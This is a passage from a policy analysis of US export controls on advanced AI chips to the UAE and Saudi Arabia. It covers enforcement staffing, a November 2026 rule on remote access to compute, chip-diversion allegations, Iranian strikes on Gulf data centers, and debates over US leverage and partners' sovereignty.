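Chavez doubts that the government has enough people to notice any of this. He argues that the agencies responsible for licensing, enforcement and economic diplomacy lack specialists and staff abroad, so Washington tends to revoke licenses only after the damage is done, which is expensive and politically harmful.

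Chavez's evidence includes testimony to Congress about staff shortages at BIS. He also cites a 2008 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, of an earlier VEU program for semiconductor equipment in China. The auditors found that BIS had no agreement with Beijing for on-site reviews and no standard procedure for inspections, and they recommended halting the program until BIS fixed such problems. The review shows that the weakness is old, but not how large it is now.

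Chavez would add staff in several places:

- BIS would get more technical teams to license AI exports, enforce the conditions, oversee infrastructure and evaluate hardware and software.
- Key embassies would get officers who work only on AI and can monitor compliance as it happens.
- The State and Commerce Departments, the White House science office and the interagency group that coordinates support for AI exports would recruit people who know the industry and economic diplomacy.
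- Experienced diplomats and technical experts would lead coordination with other countries.

Chavez doesn't give a headcount or a cost. The witnesses he cites backed a BIS budget of $223.4 million for fiscal 2025. A later request would raise the budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal 2026. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to meet or come close to that request so that BIS can handle enforcement in the Gulf. Even $303 million, which would have to fund the bureau's work worldwide, is about a third of what Chavez estimates HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips would cost.

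More staff would probably help most with drift, because they could add up approvals and compare them with what is on the site. They would help less with norm divergence, because an embassy officer with no right to see HUMAIN's logs would know little about its models beyond what is publicly reported.

### The Nvidia affair

In autumn 2026, worries about chip diversion came to involve Nvidia's chief executive. Jensen Huang, who also co-founded the company, resigned on 12 November, effective immediately, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Revell, Kazin and Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* that the company had been investigating his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) describes the person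 as a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and calls the details of the relationship unclear. Megaspeed said it takes its duty to comply with US export controls "extremely seriously".

The claim that chips went to China is the part of the scandal that matters for Chavez's argument. Elizabeth Dent writes in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that the scandal includes the "alleged rerouting" of Nvidia's most advanced chips there, and she criticizes the Trump administration's apparent passivity. These are still allegations, and by early December there seemed to be no public finding that Huang had passed anything to China or that Megaspeed had diverted chips. The known accusations don't involve G42 or HUMAIN.

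Chavez does not appear to have commented on the affair. If the allegations are true, they would support his view that Washington must assume some leakage through intermediaries. They would also expose a weakness in his account. When he matches risks to remedies, he describes leakage as something the host country might do, but the suspicions here extend to the head of the American supplier and to a company in a third country. One of the three layers in his remedy is contracts between companies, which work only if the American company reliably guards against leakage.

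### The November 2026 rule

Within days of the resignation, BIS released new controls on remote use, which took effect on 19 November. The law firm Wiley calls them "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, so the scandal may have affected their timing more than their content.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) centers on a license requirement that depends on who uses the chips and applies to data centers worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license. Those that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February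 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is about 750 H100s, far less than 1 percent of the compute in Chavez's 100,000-chip example. Data centers that share work over a network count together toward the threshold, which could matter in the UAE, where the 5 GW campus will probably become a network of separate sites.

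The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. American companies that file reports are exempt. No Gulf state is listed, and the rule's summary mentions no change to the UAE's July exemption. BIS also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after announcing that it would.

In the Gulf, the new control mainly restores a limit on remote use that stopped applying to G42 when its license conditions lapsed in July. The control should apply to G42 despite its exemption, because buyers on the July list must still follow the general rules on prohibited uses. A single standard for data centers everywhere is also closer to what Chavez asked for than a private deal with one company.

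The rule covers one kind of drift, a change in who uses the chips, but it doesn't limit a site's total size or address norm divergence. For example, if a Saudi ministry trained a surveillance model at HUMAIN, the rule would not apply because no Chinese customer would be involved.

Enforcement may be the harder part. Data centers and exporters must investigate whether their customers have Chinese owners, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must judge license applications case by case. This adds work for a bureau that Chavez already considered understaffed. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release that uses the administration's official term for AI, states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It doesn't explain why, but possible reasons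 include a shortage of expertise at BIS and a political dispute.

### Remaining gaps in the Gulf

The Washington Institute article calls the rule the most serious effort so far to close these loopholes but argues that the Gulf is still exposed. China could gain access through contractors, cloud customers, or Chinese hardware and software connected to American systems, and a trusted partner might not know. Dent therefore wants independent verification of G42's operations, ownership and partnerships, and evidence that Saudi Arabia can protect its data centers while working with both American and Chinese technology companies.

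The new rule already covers large cloud customers, so the remaining problem there is mostly detection, plus any Chinese use below the threshold. Contractors and mixed systems are clearer gaps. A technician with administrator rights could copy a model's weights without renting any compute, so a control on providing compute to Chinese companies would do little to stop this.

License conditions could address this more directly. Chavez expected Gulf licenses to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require usage logs and US inspection rights. Washington can still impose such terms on HUMAIN when it approves more chips, but in July it gave up the chance to impose them on G42, at least until the exemption expires.

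On 15 November the UAE also joined the United States, Israel, Qatar and other partners in a broader declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The signatories agreed on a "common understanding" of which technologies are sensitive and proposed five working groups on subjects including security and supply-chain cooperation. The published outline does not mention inspections of data centers.

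## Does access to computing power give Washington lasting influence?

Chavez thinks access to computing power can give Washington lasting influence, through what he calls "programmable soft power". Soft power usually means winning countries over by attraction rather than force or payment, and Chavez applies the term to infrastructure. Once a country's ministries, banks and companies run on American chips and cloud services, switching away from them becomes expensive, which gives the country a reason to stay on good terms with its supplier and accept the supplier's conditions on how it uses the technology.

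In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, a February 2026 post on his newsletter, Consensus Drift, Chavez argues that Washington keeps influence even when a partner owns its data center. The partner still needs the United States for upgrades, replacements and the most advanced AI models, and it must keep up with American security requirements as they change. He calls this "ownership-with-conditions".

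The lifespan of a chip gives a rough idea of how strong this influence is. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) assume that AI chips last about four years and the building around them fifteen. On that assumption, a Gulf operator would have to replace its chips three times before the building wore out, and Washington could set terms each time. Washington has less influence between purchases because the installed chips keep working.

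CNAS (2025), the think tank where Chavez is a fellow, argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms" for using it. Chavez says only that the United States "increases its chances" of such influence, which is easier to defend. A threat to withhold chips is much better suited to a clear offense, such as reselling them to China, than to a dispute over police surveillance, where Washington would risk billions of dollars in exports over a practice it might tolerate.

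### Four tests for access

Chavez wants Washington to publish its criteria for access and judge each country on four of them. He doesn't grade the UAE or Saudi Arabia himself, so the last column is an inference.

| Test | What Washington would ask | Likely difficulty in the Gulf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic alignment | Do the two countries share lasting interests? | Close defense ties, but also business with China |
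| Intended use | Is the use civilian and commercial, or military or mass surveillance? | HUMAIN's models will serve the Saudi government as well as industry |
| Institutional capacity | Can the country protect the technology and enforce the rules? | Little independent scrutiny of the state |
| Scale | Is the site too large for ordinary compliance checks? | Plans for 5 GW or more in each country |

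Countries with close defense and intelligence ties to the United States, especially those with strong legal institutions and a good compliance record, would get access by default. They would still have to accept basic safeguards, such as excluding Chinese hardware and declaring that the use is civilian. Chavez would let close allies preapprove data centers jointly with Washington. Countries that do badly on the tests would get less access, and the United States would do more of the checking itself.

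The AI Diffusion Rule largely determined how many chips a country could buy by its tier. With Chavez's tests, a country like Poland could make its case based on its own record, and Washington could set different terms for each project there.

The drawback is that officials would have more discretion. Chavez doesn't say how much each test should count or what a country must do to pass, and he counts a country's "geopolitical value to the United States" in its favor, a criterion that could justify almost any decision. A country that Washington turned down might still be unable to tell whether the reason was political or technical, which was his own complaint about the tiers. The UAE's July 2026 exemption from chip licenses looks much like default access, though the country would struggle to pass at least one of his tests.

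Chavez also proposes an AI Cooperation Forum to align the rules across countries. In it, the United States would help trusted partners develop their own AI under common safeguards.

### Would strict rules hand the Gulf to China?

Chavez calls for speed because he fears Chinese competition. He argues that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu "do not wait for U.S. decision-making" and that perfect rules are useless if they come after Chinese companies have taken the market.

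This assumes that China has enough chips to sell. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated China's AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and expected only 1 to 2 percent in 2026. They also say China has more than enough land and electricity to run every chip it can plausibly make. China is therefore short of chips, and any it exported would leave fewer for its own companies.

The UAE's reported quota is 500,000 Blackwell chips a year. China's output, at 1 to 2 percent of America's, would match that quota only if American output equaled 25 to 50 million Blackwells a year, which is probably well above the real figure. On these numbers, China could not replace the American supply to the UAE even if it exported everything it made.

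The Carnegie estimate dates from June 2026. Beijing could still favor a few important customers, and it could probably supply a showcase cluster of several thousand chips in Riyadh. Chinese companies can also compete in cloud services and in models, and a Gulf customer could download those models and run them on American hardware.

Chavez's own view may have shifted. In *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, he urges Washington to act "before China offers a truly competitive AI stack", which implies that China did not yet offer one in June 2026. Soliman (2026) reports in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Yousef al-Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, told a conference that May that his country was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging". An ambassador would be expected to say this, but the supply figures make the statement believable.

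Slow decisions are costly even without a Chinese rival. In Carnegie's financial model, a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100 MW data center in the United States by about $550 million, or 5.5 percent. Doubling its electricity price would reduce the value by less. This is a good reason to decide quickly, but China's shortage of chips weakens the case for lighter safeguards, because a buyer with no other large supplier will probably accept inspections.

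### When leverage runs the other way

Gulf governments can also gain influence over the United States. Chavez warns that Gulf money may draw American AI companies toward Saudi and Emirati priorities. To keep the funding, a company might stay quiet about human rights or accept rules it would otherwise resist. The money might also sway US export decisions. And if a Gulf government lost interest or ran short of funds, the United States could be stuck in huge projects that it no longer had much say over.

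Some of this may already have happened. Phenomenal World links Saudi Arabia's investment pledge to its right to import Nvidia's chips. The UAE spent years lobbying for advanced chips and eventually persuaded the Trump administration to give it the same access as European countries, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story from September. Neither account proves that money was the deciding factor, since the administration wanted to sell chips abroad anyway.

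Washington can acquire its own financial interest in chip exports. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chavez argues in a note that such "pay-to-export" models weaken American leverage and make it routine to transfer advanced technology with little oversight.

A country also gains power by hosting data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this power to that of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will likely use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, so the UAE's 5 GW campus might account for almost 5 percent of the total if the country completes it. Carrying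 out the threat would be very expensive for the UAE, though, because it would lose its customers and Washington could stop the next delivery of chips.

Chavez's remedy is vague. He recommends transparency, and oversight terms in licenses and contracts that align public and private priorities. Such terms can bind G42 or HUMAIN, but they would do little to restrain a White House that wanted the investment.

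### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Chavez's brief lists six areas of risk but omits physical attack. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centers. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two in the UAE and that another had landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026) and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Soliman says this was the first time military action had disrupted the services of a major American technology company.

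More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, MSN reported. Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions. According to the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, some Gulf governments could not legally do so because their own laws require sensitive public data to stay in the country. They had passed these laws partly to reduce their dependence on foreign infrastructure.

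The attacks also raise a question about programmable soft power, which assumes that other countries want American infrastructure. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the Amazon systems that hosted Gulf banking and government services were also processing targeting data for US military operations. Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Advisers to Gulf governments now ask whether siding with the United States made their countries safer or made them targets.

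The attacks could strengthen or weaken American influence. Gulf states that fear more of them may need American air defense more, but they may also ask for protection as a condition of hosting American data centers. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that the United States becomes dependent too when the infrastructure is abroad, in a region where Iran and its allies have long attacked pipelines and refineries.

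Soliman believes the Gulf can defend its data centers. He writes that by 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 95 percent of them had failed to hit anything. But the other 403 did hit, and only a few of those put Amazon's sites out of service for half a year. He recommends spreading capacity over several sites and adding backup power, stronger buildings and dedicated air defenses, all of which would raise the cost.

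The war may also have unsettled customers. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant of the UAE campus but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to MSN. Epoch AI, a research group, doesn't expect a long war to matter greatly to the global AI buildout unless it escalates dramatically, though it lists Gulf funding among the things at risk.

Chavez does not appear to have written about the strikes, or to have returned to the Gulf deals in his newsletter since June 2026.

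### The sovereignty gap

In 2025 Chavez wrote mostly about how Washington could keep control of its technology. His 2026 essays focus more on buyers' fears. In February he described a "sovereignty gap" between what the United States offers and what many countries want. The Trump administration promises "sovereign AI" built on American technology, with each partner deciding how to set up and use its systems. But partners would still depend on the United States for chips and leading models, and many countries want sovereign AI to reduce that dependence.

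European officials worry about a technology "kill switch". Companies that advised the Commerce Department on its AI export program warned that the US government might disrupt or withdraw services. Another concern is the CLOUD Act, an American law that can force a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if it is stored abroad.

Chavez thinks the Gulf states are better placed than most countries to adopt American AI now and develop alternatives later. In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* he calls them "live experiments" in importing American AI while building national companies (G42 and HUMAIN). They have the money to do both, which poorer countries probably lack.

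On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that day, as *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts. The order reportedly cut off even the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models.

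The order may not have been aimed at foreign customers. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, attributes it to domestic cybersecurity concerns and argues that officials chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* also allows that the main aim may have been to take the models offline. This should not reassure partners, because good relations with Washington would not have protected them.

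The order concerned models, which a company can switch off remotely, so the risk differs between the Gulf deals. If Stargate UAE depends on OpenAI's models, as Chavez expects, a similar order could stop part of its work at once. HUMAIN plans to run Saudi models on its own Nvidia chips and could probably continue for years without new deliveries. The arrangement that gives Washington the most control is therefore also the riskiest for the host, and Chavez doesn't weigh that risk in his 2025 comparison.

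### Revocable access and credible assurance

Chavez proposes assurance, meaning commitments on access, licensing and policy that would survive a change of government. In February he suggested clearer terms on when Washington may suspend a service, and practical rights for partners to move their systems elsewhere if US policy changes. His wider goal is "managed interdependence", in which partners would build on a shared set of technologies led by the United States and its allies, with assurances strong enough to keep them from leaving.

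This conflicts with programmable soft power, which works partly because Washington can withdraw access. Washington would give up much of its leverage by promising never to do so, but partners would feel no safer if it could break the promise whenever it liked.

Chavez replies that an assurance is not a guarantee, and that the United States should not have to keep supplying a country that becomes an adversary or uses American technology against American interests. He admits in a note that he doesn't know how partners would respond to this exception.

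The distinction can work in principle. A landlord who can evict a tenant only for listed reasons and with notice still has some power over the tenant, but the tenant can plan ahead. However, the list has to be narrow, and "national interests" can cover almost anything. The list would also have to restrain Washington when its motives are domestic, because otherwise it would not have helped anyone in June.

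Chavez wants the commitments to be "explicit and binding" but doesn't explain what would bind a future president. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule. The UAE's present terms offer little certainty, since G42's license exemption expires in April 2027.

### Soliman and Carnegie on where to build

Mohammed Soliman is more enthusiastic than Chavez about the Gulf deals. In his January memo for the Middle East Institute, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), he describes a "compute marathon" with China in which the country with the most compute leads. He therefore thinks the United States should add capacity abroad, and he sees the Gulf approvals as a "plug-and-play" model for East Africa and South Asia. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) similarly calls Gulf capacity a "force multiplier" for American AI.

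This argument includes Gulf compute in America's total. That is reasonable for a data center that Microsoft runs, but less so for one where HUMAIN decides who gets the chips. Chavez's case for oversight is based on that difference.

The Carnegie paper also supports building abroad and working with the Gulf, but it warns against relying too much on the Gulf, citing governments' ties with China, their interest in surveillance and the danger of war. It instead favors a loose, US-led coalition of democracies that share energy, capital and supply chains. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, two of its authors, also co-wrote the Just Security critique of the UAE's exemption, and Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary.

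Both sides accept that the Gulf has advantages but disagree about their size. Soliman stresses cheap energy, long-term state investment and location. He writes that a signal from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel to the Gulf and back, compared with 150 to 200 for the US East Coast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues answer that such delays don't yet matter for most uses of AI. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity, since the six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

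Their model does rank the UAE first among ten countries, mainly because construction there is fast, but a data center there is worth only about 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. A six-month delay lowers the value of an American site by about as much. If the war slowed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would fall to fourth place.

Speed is a bigger problem for the Carnegie plan. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and a new data center can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. The plan calls for governments to speed up permits and grid connections, which would take political effort. Chavez similarly warns in a note to his brief that the Gulf approach may not work elsewhere, because Gulf rulers can commit billions within months, while democratic governments have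 to get budgets through their legislatures.
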